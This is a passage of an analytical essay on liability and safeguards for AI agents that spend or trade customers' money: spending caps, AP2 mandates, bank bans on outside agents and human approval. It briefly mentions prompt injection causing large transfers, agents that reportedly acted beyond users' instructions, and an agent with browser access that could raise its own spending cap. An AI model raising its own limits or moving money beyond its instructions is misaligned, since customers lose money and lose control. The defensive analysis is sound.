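- The customer's request was specific enough to check, which rules out words like "best" or "really nice".

If a customer asks for a flight under $400 and the agent pays $600, American Express can compare the two numbers and refund the full price. This design addresses most of the weaknesses in Shavell's model. The record makes the error easy to trace, the customer can file a claim instead of a lawsuit, and American Express has far more money than a typical agent developer. It can also refuse to register agents that make too many mistakes. However, the company reserves the right to change the terms at any time, so customers can't rely on the promise as they could on a law.

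### Who would pay for an agent's error

Whether the firm should repay the loss is not yet settled. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it is unclear in the UK whether the customer, the developer, the payment firm or the merchant is liable. In the United States, Goodwin expects the main legal risk to come from disputes between customers and the platforms that run their agents. Even Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, said in June that she wants Congress to look at the question. Her exchange was published in the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

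If the party best able to prevent an error should pay for it, then who pays depends on how the agent reaches the money. The broker should pay when the agent is built into its own app, since it chose the models and can test them. When an outside agent connects to a broker, the developer controls the agent and the broker controls which orders it accepts. Splitting the loss between them, as the UK does between the two banks, would give both a reason to take care. The developer would also need capital or insurance, or the broker would end up paying for everything.

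The case for making the bank repay is weakest when a customer gives an agent their password, because the bank may not know that an agent is there. The bank can still hold a suspicious payment, but its cheapest precaution may be to block agents altogether. Sometimes there is no firm that could repay the loss. Pash set up his agent, Lobstar Wilde, himself and gave it a crypto wallet, so a repayment rule for banks and brokers would not have helped him.

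Repayment also works better for payments than for investments. A broker that refunded every bad trade would be offering the free bet described earlier, because the customer would keep the gains and the broker would cover the losses. A £100 excess would do little to discourage a customer from claiming back a £10,000 bet. The broker could avoid this by refunding only trades that break a recorded instruction, as American Express plans to do for purchases. This rule would cover a customer whose agent was told to buy $100 of a stock and bought $39,000, but not one whose agent was told to pick good stocks and lost most of the account.

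## The view that limits should be fixed in advance

A customer who gives an agent $500 and no way to reach more can lose only $500, however the agent fails. A prospective limit, such as a spending cap on an exchange's server, applies the same idea more widely. Someone sets the limit before the agent acts, and a system the agent cannot change enforces it.

The main attraction of this view is that nobody has to predict how an agent will go wrong. Pash did not foresee the crash that led Lobstar Wilde to give away its tokens, but a wallet with a $500 cap on each transfer would have blocked the gift. The same cap would also block a large transfer caused by prompt injection or a misread instruction.

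Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, is based on this reasoning. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's designers accept that an agent may make a poor purchase and rely on limits to keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

An instruction to spend no more than $500 is not a prospective limit, because the agent may misread, forget or ignore it. Coinbase warns customers that "an instruction to the agent is not a server-enforced session spending limit". Telling the agent to ask for confirmation before it acts has the same weakness. When Coinbase tested how AI apps place orders, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order immediately.

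### How to calculate the most an agent can lose

If an agent can only spend money, the most it can lose before someone stops it is

L = min{M, K(T), c × r × T}

where

- M is the money the agent can reach,
- T is the time before someone intervenes,
- K(T) is the most that any cumulative cap, such as a daily one, allows over that time,
- c is the cap on each payment, and
- r is the number of payments the agent makes per hour.

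The loss cannot exceed any of the three amounts in the brackets, so the smallest one is the bound.

Suppose an agent has access to $60,000 and can pay at most $200 at a time. On Friday evening a fault makes it start sending 60 payments an hour, and the customer notices 48 hours later, on Sunday evening. The per-payment cap allows 200 × 60 × 48 = $576,000 in that time, so it doesn't protect any of the $60,000. The agent can spend it all in five hours, with 300 payments. The table shows how other limits would change the result.

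| Limits in force | Most the agent can lose in 48 hours |
|---|---|
| $200 per payment | $60,000 |
| $200 per payment, and one payment an hour | $9,600 |
| $200 per payment, and $500 in any 24 hours | about $1,000 |
| A dedicated account holding $800, with no caps | $800 |

A per-payment cap helps against a single large mistake, such as Lobstar Wilde's gift, but does little against a small one that the agent keeps repeating.

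The $1,000 figure assumes a rolling cap, which counts everything the agent spent in the previous 24 hours. If the cap resets at midnight instead, the 48 hours include parts of Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and the agent can spend $1,500.

A daily cap also depends on someone noticing the problem. At $500 a day, a customer who only reads monthly statements could lose $15,000 in 30 days and the full $60,000 in 120 days. A dedicated account limits the loss to its balance, however long the problem goes unnoticed. Letting the agent's permission expire after a week would also limit the loss, to about $3,500 at $500 a day, even if the customer never checks.

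Separate caps for each payee do not cap the total. An agent that can pay each of ten suppliers $200 a day can spend $2,000 a day, and adding an eleventh supplier raises this to $2,200 without anyone changing a cap. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires an overall cap, on either the amount or the number of payments, whenever a customer adds a payee to an agent's list. Swapping one payee for another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

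For investments, the formula usually overstates the loss, because an agent that spends $500 on shares still holds the shares. But some trades can lose more than the agent spends.

### When the balance stops being a limit

A dedicated account limits the loss to its balance only if no other money can flow in and the agent cannot take on debt. Automatic top-ups break the first condition. Suppose the customer keeps $1,000 in the agent's account and $59,000 in savings, and the bank moves another $1,000 from savings whenever the agent's balance falls below $200. The agent can then spend the whole $60,000. Topping up by hand is much safer, because an empty account is a useful warning that something may have gone wrong.

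Borrowing breaks the second condition. Suppose an agent has $10,000 of a customer's money, borrows another $10,000 from the broker and buys $20,000 of one stock. If the stock falls 60% overnight, the shares are worth $8,000. After selling them, the customer still owes the broker $2,000, so the total loss is $12,000 on a $10,000 deposit. Brokers normally sell a customer's shares before this happens, but they can't if the price falls while the market is closed.

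Writing options can be worse. An agent that writes a call option gets a fee now for promising to sell shares later at a fixed price. Suppose it gets $300 for promising to sell 100 shares at $50 each, without owning them, and a takeover bid lifts the price to $120. The agent has to buy the shares for $12,000 and sell them for $5,000, so the customer loses $6,700 after counting the fee. The possible loss has no upper limit because the share price has none. If the agent had bought the same option for $300, the customer could have lost only that amount.

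This matters for Robinhood's customers because their agents can now trade more than shares. The Information reports that Robinhood soon added options, and Finder also lists crypto. Customers should therefore find out which strategies the agent can use, and whether it can borrow, before treating the deposit as the most they can lose.

### Robinhood's account and card

To set up agentic trading, a customer connects an agent, opens a separate account when Robinhood prompts them to, and moves money into it. The agent can trade only in that account, so M in the formula falls from everything the customer has at Robinhood to the amount they deposit.

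Approvals add a second limit if the broker enforces them. Robinhood's built-in agents need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns this setting off. With an outside agent, approval seems to depend partly on the agent. Robinhood tells customers that an agent can trade without confirmation if they have told it not to ask. An agent that misunderstood the customer's instructions might therefore trade without approval.

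Even with the separate account, the agent can still read the customer's other Robinhood accounts, including their account numbers. If it passed this information to a fraudster, the customer could lose money that the agent itself could not move.

The virtual card needs a different kind of limit, because a credit card has no balance to run out. This is presumably why Robinhood requires a monthly limit when the customer doesn't approve each purchase. After the agent enters the card number at the checkout, the shop submits the charge through the card network, and the issuer approves it if it fits within what remains of the monthly limit.

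By then the agent and the shop both have a working card number. A thief who stole it could use it at other shops, but only up to what remains of that month's limit, because the limit applies to the card no matter who uses it. If the limit resets on a fixed date, a fault that continues past that date can use up two months' limits.

Robinhood also lets customers ask for an alert when a purchase exceeds an amount they choose. Stripe and Ramp offer virtual cards for agents too (Fortune, 2026).

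### Coinbase's caps

When Coinbase launched its product for agents in June, it compared the product to "giving a gift card rather than handing over your bank account". The product did not yet have limits on trade size. Customers can now cap the size of each order and the total of all orders over a rolling 24 hours.

The customer can first create a separate portfolio on Coinbase's website, fund it, and give the agent access to that portfolio only, then set the two caps on a settings page. Whenever the agent places or edits an order, Coinbase's servers estimate its value in dollars and reject the order if it would exceed either cap. They also reject any order they cannot value, which seems wise given how widely estimates of Lobstar Wilde's tokens varied. A cap of zero stops all new orders.

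These caps are better than a daily limit that resets at midnight, but the gift card comparison holds only if the customer sets things up carefully:

- Orders have no cap until the customer sets one, and the agent can use the main account instead of a separate portfolio.
- The separate portfolio can trade only crypto that the agent buys outright. US futures are available only in the customer's default portfolio, so an agent that trades them has to work outside the separate one.
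- The caps do not apply when the agent closes a position or moves money between the customer's own portfolios. An agent with permission to use several portfolios could therefore top up the one it trades from.
- Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so an order at the market price can end up costing slightly more than the cap. The customer can avoid this by having the agent specify the amount to spend.

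Coinbase's agents cannot withdraw money, except to pay a short list of data providers up to $5 at a time in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. Coinbase has no session or daily budget for these payments, although it says other controls may apply. The $5 cap would let an agent making 60 payments an hour spend $14,400 in 48 hours. A thief could not easily collect this money, because it goes to companies Coinbase has chosen, but a faulty agent could waste it.

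The ban on withdrawals probably protects customers more than the caps do. A customer usually still owns something after a bad trade, but has nothing after a withdrawal to a stranger's wallet. Kraken, another crypto exchange, does let an agent start withdrawals if the customer gives it a permission called "funding". Kraken recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and setting size limits on the key that connects them.

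An agent that connects only through Coinbase's tools cannot change a cap on Coinbase's servers. But some customers also let their agents control a web browser. If the customer is logged in to Coinbase in that browser, the agent may be able to open the settings page and raise its own cap, unless Coinbase requires a further check. To be safe, the customer has to keep the agent from reaching the settings page.

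### Card tokens that work for one purchase

A card number works at almost any shop, which is much more authority than an agent needs to buy groceries. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for checkouts by agents, uses restricted card tokens in place of card numbers. Each token is valid only for a set amount and currency, at one merchant, for one checkout session, until it expires.

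Suppose an agent has filled an $80 grocery basket. It gets a token for $80 at that grocer and hands it over at the checkout. The grocer passes the token to its payment provider, which should refuse a charge of $90, a charge from another shop or a charge after the token expires. A thief who stole the token could therefore spend at most $80 at that grocer before it expired, whereas a stolen virtual card number with $500 left on its limit could be used to spend $500 almost anywhere.

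A restricted token limits one purchase, though, not the number of purchases. If the agent can get a new $200 token every minute, it can spend the whole $60,000 in five hours, just as it could with a $200 cap on each payment. The customer still needs a cumulative cap or a small balance.

### One purchase from instruction to settlement

AP2 goes further than a restricted token by recording what the customer wanted. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what the customer has authorised an agent to buy or pay, and within what limits. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Either can be open, setting limits on a future purchase, or closed, authorising one exact purchase.

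AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition shoes. Under the current version, 0.2, the purchase works as follows if the customer is away when the agent buys them:

1. The customer asks the agent to buy one pair from a particular shop for at most $200. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which names the shoes and the shop, and an open payment mandate, which sets the $200 maximum and names the shop as the only payee.
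2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows these limits to the customer. The customer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. The mandates name the agent's digital key, so no other program can use them, and they expire after an hour.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes at $199.
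4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this exact purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the customer's card. The credential provider checks the signatures, the amount and the payee, then issues a payment token. The card network may check the mandates too.
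6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the cart matches the checkout it signed and that the customer allowed these shoes. It then starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and submits the charge. The card network and the card's issuer then settle it like any other card payment, because AP2 does not change that stage.
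8. The payment processor and the shop return signed receipts, which both sides can use in a dispute.

Most of the checks happen in the fifth and sixth steps. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to carry them out, even when the shop or the credential provider also uses a language model. The table shows who should catch which problems.

| Problem | Who should catch it |
|---|---|
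| The shop raises the price to $250 | The credential provider |
| The agent tries to pay a different shop | The credential provider |
| The cart holds different shoes at the same price | The shop |
| Someone alters the cart after the agent signs | The shop |
| The shop sends fake shoes | Nobody at the time of purchase |
| Another shop sells the same shoes for $120 | Nobody |

The protection against buying the wrong item is weaker than the protection against paying too much. Only the shop has to check the goods against the customer's limits, and the shop wants to make the sale. A dishonest shop could skip this check. The credential provider would still limit the loss to $200, but the customer would have to win a dispute to get the money back. The mandates would help them prove what they had asked for.

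AP2 also lets one company play several or all of these roles. A company that supplied the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet would be checking its own work. Separate companies are safer because the same bug is less likely to affect all of them.

### Who keeps the running total

For tasks that involve more than one purchase, AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification lets a customer add a total budget, a list of payees, a range of dates and a rule for how often the agent can buy. For example, a mandate might allow one purchase of up to $100 a month for 12 months, with a total budget of $1,000. The budget is the tighter limit here, since the monthly purchases could otherwise reach $1,200.

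A signature can prove that the customer set a $1,000 budget but not how much of it the agent has already spent. Someone has to add up the earlier payments and refuse any that would exceed the budget. If the agent can use the same mandate with two wallets and each keeps its own total, the agent may be able to spend $2,000.

A similar problem affects mandates for a single purchase. Suppose the agent in the shoe example starts five checkouts at once and signs a closed mandate for each. Each purchase costs $199 and passes the $200 check, but together they cost $995. AP2 tells the agent's side not to do this. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Leaving this check optional is odd in a standard that treats the agent as a potential attacker. A $200 mandate limits the customer's loss to $200 only if someone other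 than the agent makes sure it is used only once.

Jiang and colleagues found that this kind of problem is common. They used a proof tool to check four payment standards, including AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and found 40 previously undocumented problems. In many of them, each step follows the rules but the combined result is not what the customer authorised. The problems are in the written standards, and companies that use those standards may have added their own checks.

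The AP2 specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment in whole cents, so the $200 limit in the shoe mandate appears as 20000, but another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one company wrote a limit in cents and another read it in dollars, a $200 limit would become a $20,000 limit. AP2 is still at an early version, and Google has handed its further development to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. These problems are fairly easy to fix, but until someone fixes them, a customer's own cap at the bank or card issuer is a better guarantee than a mandate alone.

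### Whether limits make agents less useful

A limit also blocks things the customer wants. A $500 daily cap, for example, would stop an agent from booking a $900 flight or paying $1,800 in rent. If a customer has to step in for everything important, there is less reason to use an agent.

This drawback is often small, because most people make few large payments. If three of an agent's 200 monthly payments exceed the cap and the customer can approve those three by hand, the agent still handles the other 197 alone. The customer is also likely to read three requests a month more carefully than 200. AP2 lets a shop or a credential provider bring the customer back to approve a purchase that the agent can't complete within its limits.

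Approval works badly when speed matters. The AP2 documentation gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The tickets might sell out while the customer is asleep. Raising the daily cap to $1,000 would solve this but also let the agent spend twice as much on everything else. A mandate for up to $1,000, valid for one day and one ticket seller, is a better solution. It adds at most $1,000 to what the customer could lose, provided the agent can't use it twice.

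Daily caps suit payments better than investing. Suppose an agent manages $60,000, with 80% in shares and 20% in bonds, and the customer asks for an even split. The agent has to sell $18,000 of shares and buy bonds with the proceeds. Under a $500 daily cap, the purchases alone would take 36 days. A cap high enough to allow the change in one day would do little to stop a runaway agent. For trading, it is usually better to limit the money in the account and rule out borrowing and written options.

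Limits can also trap a customer in a bad position. If an agent has bought something risky, the customer may want the agent to sell it quickly, even after reaching the daily cap. This is probably why Coinbase exempts orders that close a position and never blocks cancellations. The exemption makes sense, but it also lets a faulty agent sell everything at a bad moment without reaching the cap.

Customers who find a limit annoying may raise it or turn it off. A limit works only if people leave it on, so one that is slightly too loose may protect more people than one that is much too tight. Some payment schemes avoid the problem by setting limits that customers can't change.

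### What a signed mandate proves

The second objection is that a mandate shows what the customer authorised, not whether the purchase was good. The customer in the concert example also asked for seats close to the stage. AP2's standard limits can cap the price at $1,000, but they include no simple way to specify "close". The agent could buy two seats at the back for $999 and pass every check.

A mandate may not even show what the customer meant, because the agent drafts the limits and the customer only approves them. If someone manipulates the agent into writing $2,000 instead of $200, the trusted surface will show $2,000, but a customer in a hurry might still approve it. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, though they had no complete public AP2 service to test. In some versions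 of AP2, the agent's provider signs on the customer's behalf, so the signature shows only that the provider vouches for the approval.

A customer can avoid much of this problem by setting a separate cap once, at the bank or card issuer. If the card has a $500 monthly limit, a mistaken $2,000 mandate can't cost the customer $2,000. The agent doesn't help draft the card's limit, and the customer can choose it when they aren't in the middle of a purchase.

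Mandates can also affect who pays for a mistake. In the earlier example, an agent told to stay under $500 sent $9,000 to the wrong company. If the limit had been in a signed mandate, the credential provider should have refused the payment. If it had paid anyway, the customer would have had a record showing that the payment broke the limit. But a signed mandate would hurt a customer who wanted a refund for a foolish $199 purchase within the limits, because it would show that the customer had authorised the purchase.

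The objection is right, but it only slightly weakens the case for limits. Nobody can write a rule that blocks every bad purchase, since people disagree about which purchases are bad, but a limit ensures that the customer can afford the ones that get through. That is decent protection for someone who loses $199 on shoes. It is less reassuring for someone who puts $60,000 in an agent's trading account, because the agent could lose most of it through bad decisions while staying within every limit.

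### Why a limit per customer does not limit the total

If one million agents each lose $500, their customers lose $500 million, even though no agent has exceeded its limit. How likely this is depends on whether the agents fail separately or together.

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of losing its full $500. If the failures are independent, about 100 customers a year lose $500 each, about $50,000 in total. Now suppose instead that all the agents share a model with a single hidden fault, which has the same 1 in 10,000 chance a year of appearing. In almost every year nobody loses anything, but when the fault appears the total loss is $500 million. The average loss is $50,000 a year in both cases, so someone who looked only at the average, or at one customer's risk, could not tell them apart.

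The limit still gives customers most of the protection they need, because it is much better for a million people to lose $500 each than for a thousand people to lose $500,000 each. The total loss, $500 million in both cases, matters more to a firm that has promised refunds. A small developer with $2 million in assets could pay each of the million customers only $2.

The total also matters to thieves. A $500 limit makes it hardly worthwhile to attack one customer's agent, but a prompt injection that worked on a million agents could still be worth $500 million. Lower limits reduce that sum in proportion, but they don't remove the incentive to look for one attack that works on every agent.

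Trading creates a further problem, because customers' losses can spread to people who do not use agents. If 200,000 agents each sold $500 of the same small company's shares on the same morning, they would sell $100 million in total. The price would probably fall sharply, and everyone else who owned the shares would lose money too, even though no agent had broken its limit.

A broker could add a limit on the total, for instance by pausing all agents' orders in a stock when they far exceed the usual amount. This would also block customers whose agents were working properly, which may be acceptable if the pause is short. But a broker sees only its own customers' orders. If the same model ran agents at Robinhood, Coinbase and Kraken, each firm might see a modest rise in selling and find no reason to stop it.

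## The view that outside agents should not move money

Barring an agent from sending payments, in effect a spending limit of zero, prevents it from paying the wrong person. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move their customers' money.

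JPMorgan was the first to object. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. "You don't want rogue agents," he said, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). One of his examples was Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September. Muse can send emails and book travel, and users can connect their bank accounts to it through Plaid, which passes bank data to apps with the customer's consent.

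| Firm | What it blocks | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that log in with a customer's password or act for retail customers | Data sharing through companies like Plaid |
| Citigroup | Outside agents that log in or make transactions on its website or app | Read-only access through certain data-sharing companies |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits, until it has settled who is liable | Approved connections that read balances |
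| Schwab | Agents that log in as the client, and any transfer of money by a model | Trading through an approved connection, and read-only access for financial advisers |

Bank of America also emailed customers to ask them not to share their passwords with AI assistants, as Keverenge reported in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (2026).

Less is known about the other two large banks. Unnamed sources told Axios that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) lists Wells Fargo among the banks that block agents, but the bank's best-documented step is the change to its liability terms.

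### Schwab lets a model trade but not transfer

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on 28 October that in a typical week the firm might see a particular agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). PYMNTS identifies the agent as Muse. Even 50 attempts a week would be very few for a firm that holds $13.33 trillion for its clients, and Wurster takes this as a sign that few clients want to hand over their passwords. He may be right, but Schwab can count only the agents it detects, so the total would leave out any agent that looks like a person using a web browser.

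EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot in which traders can connect one AI model through Schwab's own MCP system. Schwab controls the login and does not let the model move money out of a client's account. It plans to add more clients and models in the coming months.

Coinbase distinguishes between trading and transferring money, which is sensible because a bad trade rarely loses everything. Scalable Capital made the same distinction when it opened to AI assistants in August. The assistants could not make payments or withdrawals, and users had to approve each trade.

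But a ban on transfers does not stop all theft. Suppose a fraudster owns most of a tiny company's shares, which are worth $1 each, and plants false news that persuades an agent to buy 2,000 of them at $3. The client pays $6,000 for shares that soon fall back to $1 and loses $4,000, most of it to the fraudster, although the agent never made a transfer. Schwab would also need trading limits, such as a ban on buying thinly traded shares.

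### The case for keeping agents out

The strongest argument for the blocks is that when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't enforce the limits in the customer's instructions because it never sees them. In the earlier formula for the largest loss, M is then everything the login can reach, and the only caps are the ones the bank applies to the customer.

The bank also has trouble telling the agent from a thief, because both log in with the customer's password. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reported the view of two industry leaders that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer.

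This creates a risk even for people who never use an agent, because it makes automation nearly useless as a warning sign of theft. Suppose a bank detects 1,000 automated logins a month, all by thieves, and blocks them. Then customers' own agents add another 99,000. If the bank lets automated logins through, the thieves get in too, but if it investigates them all, 99% of its work goes on genuine customers.

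Finally, blocking a payment is much easier than recovering the money after it has left the account. A bank that has completed a transfer usually has to ask the receiving bank for help, and the recipient may already have withdrawn the money. Bank of America says it is working with agent providers to prevent cases in which customers cannot trace money an agent has moved.

These arguments are very strong against agents that log in with the customer's password. They are much weaker against an agent that identifies itself and connects with its own permissions, because the bank can then cap what it spends, restrict whom it pays and cut it off without locking out the customer. An official way for agents to connect would also let banks treat unidentified automation as suspicious again.

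### What the Axios report established

Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 22 October, that major US banks had detected outside agents inside customers' accounts and that some of these agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The article also said that some had contacted the banks' call centres. One official said the industry had grave concerns.

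JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab have said publicly that they restrict agents, and Schwab has described the attempts it blocks. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an agent went beyond its instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report, and that Axios did not say each bank it named had confirmed an incident. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. The Axios article does not describe any customer who lost money.

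Mills also reports that many banks cannot tell whether the user is directing an agent's activity. A bank that sees a $9,000 payment but not the customer's instructions can't tell whether the agent disobeyed. Even a call to the bank may come from an agent trying to finish a task. Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026) that in many cases customers had given an agent their login details.

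The report is decent evidence that agents are getting into accounts, but weak evidence that they are disobeying their users once inside. The case for the blocks doesn't depend on disobedience, since an obedient agent with a password can still misread a bill.

### Whether the banks are protecting their deposits

Critics suspect that the banks are also protecting their profits. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, about 16% of their liabilities. Albu describes a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that agents could automatically move people's spare cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. Even at 3.3%, a customer with $10,000 to spare would earn $330 a year instead of $10.

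Paying 3% on all those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. This is an upper bound, because people keep some of the money in checking accounts to pay bills. Paying 3% on a quarter of the deposits would cost about $12 billion, which is still a strong reason for the banks to dislike agents that shop around for higher rates.

The timing of the blocks also fits a concern about losing deposits. US banks have themselves been telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) discusses the blocks alongside growing competition for deposits from crypto firms. Pizzolato's *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?* (2026) had reported in August on fears that agents would come between banks and their customers.

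The banks are also building their own tools. Schwab has an assistant called Charley. JPMorgan's Smart Cash aims to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). JPMorgan therefore seems to accept that software can safely move a client's idle cash, at least when JPMorgan runs the software and keeps the client. But a bank can test and limit its own tool in ways it cannot with an outside agent.

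The banks' best reply to the charge that they are protecting their deposits is that they still allow read-only access. An agent with that access can see $10,000 idle and tell the customer about a better account, and the customer can move the money in a few minutes. If deposits were the banks' only concern, they would want to block this too. Critics can answer that customers have been able to move their money by hand for years and mostly haven't, so the banks lose little by allowing read-only access.

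The official routes that the banks build next should help to show whether security is their real reason for restricting outside agents. An agent that can send money only to an account in the customer's own name at another bank is far less useful to a thief than one that can pay anybody. Some checks would still be necessary, because a thief could open an account in the customer's name. But transfers between a customer's own accounts are also the ones that would cost the banks their cheap deposits. If the banks let agents pay strangers' invoices but not move savings to a rival, the security explanation will be hard to believe.

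A better public-interest argument for caution about deposits is that many agents could move them at once. If a million agents each moved $10,000 on the same morning, because one bank had raised its rate or because of a false rumour, $10 billion would leave within hours. Banks lend out most of what they hold, so a sudden outflow can hurt even a healthy one. This is a reason to slow very large outflows, but it doesn't justify keeping each customer's savings at 0.1% interest.

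### Riskier routes, and the banks' answer

Blocks may also push determined customers towards riskier workarounds. If a bank's website blocks a customer's agent, the customer could run it in their own browser on their usual computer, where it is harder to detect. Another customer might move money to a crypto wallet that any agent can use, where no bank can stop or reverse a payment. TechRadar's opinion piece *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* expresses hope that the banks will stop short of a full ban.

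Nobody has yet published figures on how many customers do this. If Wurster is right that few clients want agents in their accounts, the number is probably small for now, but it will grow if agents become more useful and the banks offer no alternative.

The banks say the blocks are temporary. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way for agents to connect, and executives told Axios they need to find a middle ground because customers will want agents. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard under which an agent would identify itself and get the customer's permission. Beliūnas says some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official route.

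Albu says regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, though PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are now examining the banks' liability terms. A temporary block on password logins seems reasonable, but none of the banks has given an end date, and a bank that profits from the delay has little incentive to lift the block.

### What a person's approval catches

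Bank of America holds that a person should approve money leaving an account. Under this position, an agent might still help with payments by preparing a transfer for the customer to confirm.

Approval works well when the mistake is obvious on the screen. A customer who expected a bill under $500 would probably notice a request to pay $9,000. But a request to approve Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million tokens might have meant little to Pash at a glance, whereas a request to send $250,000 would surely have stopped him. The bank should therefore write the request itself, in dollars, and not rely on the agent's description.

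Approval protects customers much less when the same false information misleads both them and the agent. Victims of authorised push payment fraud, for example, approve the payments themselves. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a real supplier's name and the wrong account number, the agent may prepare the payment and the customer may confirm it.

The agent also must not be able to approve its own requests. If the bank emails a confirmation code and the agent can read the customer's email, the agent can enter the code. A fingerprint check on the customer's phone is safer.

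### How carefully people approve

The larger problem is that people approve requests out of habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users for permission before certain actions, and Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that they approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may be fine, so judging whether users are careless requires knowing how often they approve the bad ones.

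Laboratory research suggests that people are more likely to miss errors when those errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking an amount and a payee is easier than searching a cluttered picture, but disastrous payments should also be much rarer than one in 100.

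Doctors face a similar problem with software that warns them about unsafe prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, because the software often warned about harmless combinations. Such needless warnings also teach people to stop reading alerts. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per patient visit.

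A warning can still work if it is usually right and looks serious. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear on harmless sites, but Chrome and Firefox users clicked through less than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing.

Suppose an agent prepares 200 payments a month for each of a million customers, and one payment in 10,000 is disastrous. That makes 20,000 disastrous payments a month. If customers miss 30% of them, as in Wolfe's experiment, approval stops 14,000 and lets 6,000 through. This is a large improvement, but approval doesn't limit the size of the payments that get through. A customer who absent-mindedly approves a $60,000 transfer loses $60,000, whereas a $500 cap would have limited the loss to $500.

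Customers may also turn approval off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when something went wrong. That is reasonable for programming, because a programmer can usually restore the old code, but a customer who interrupts an agent after it has sent a transfer has acted too late.

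A bank can make approval more reliable by asking for it less often, such as only for new payees and for payments above $500. The threshold would also have to apply to the day's total, because many smaller payments can add up to a large sum.

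## Does punishment after the event reach rare, large losses?

The four views differ first on timing. Leaving the loss with the customer and making the firm repay it both rely on the law acting afterwards, whereas a hard limit or a ban works beforehand. If the threat of a later penalty already makes firms careful about rare disasters, the case for limits and bans is weaker.

Robo-advisers are the closest precedent for software that manages ordinary people's money. They are registered investment advisers whose software runs clients' portfolios by fixed rules. The SEC (2018) announced its first two cases against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018. The firms in those cases and in later ones settled without admitting or denying the findings.

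### Four orders against robo-advisers

Two of the four main orders concern tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $9,000. The software sells it so the client can deduct the $1,000 loss from other gains or income, then buys a similar fund with the proceeds. But if the client buys the first fund again within 30 days, US tax law treats the sale as a "wash sale", and the client can't use the loss that year.

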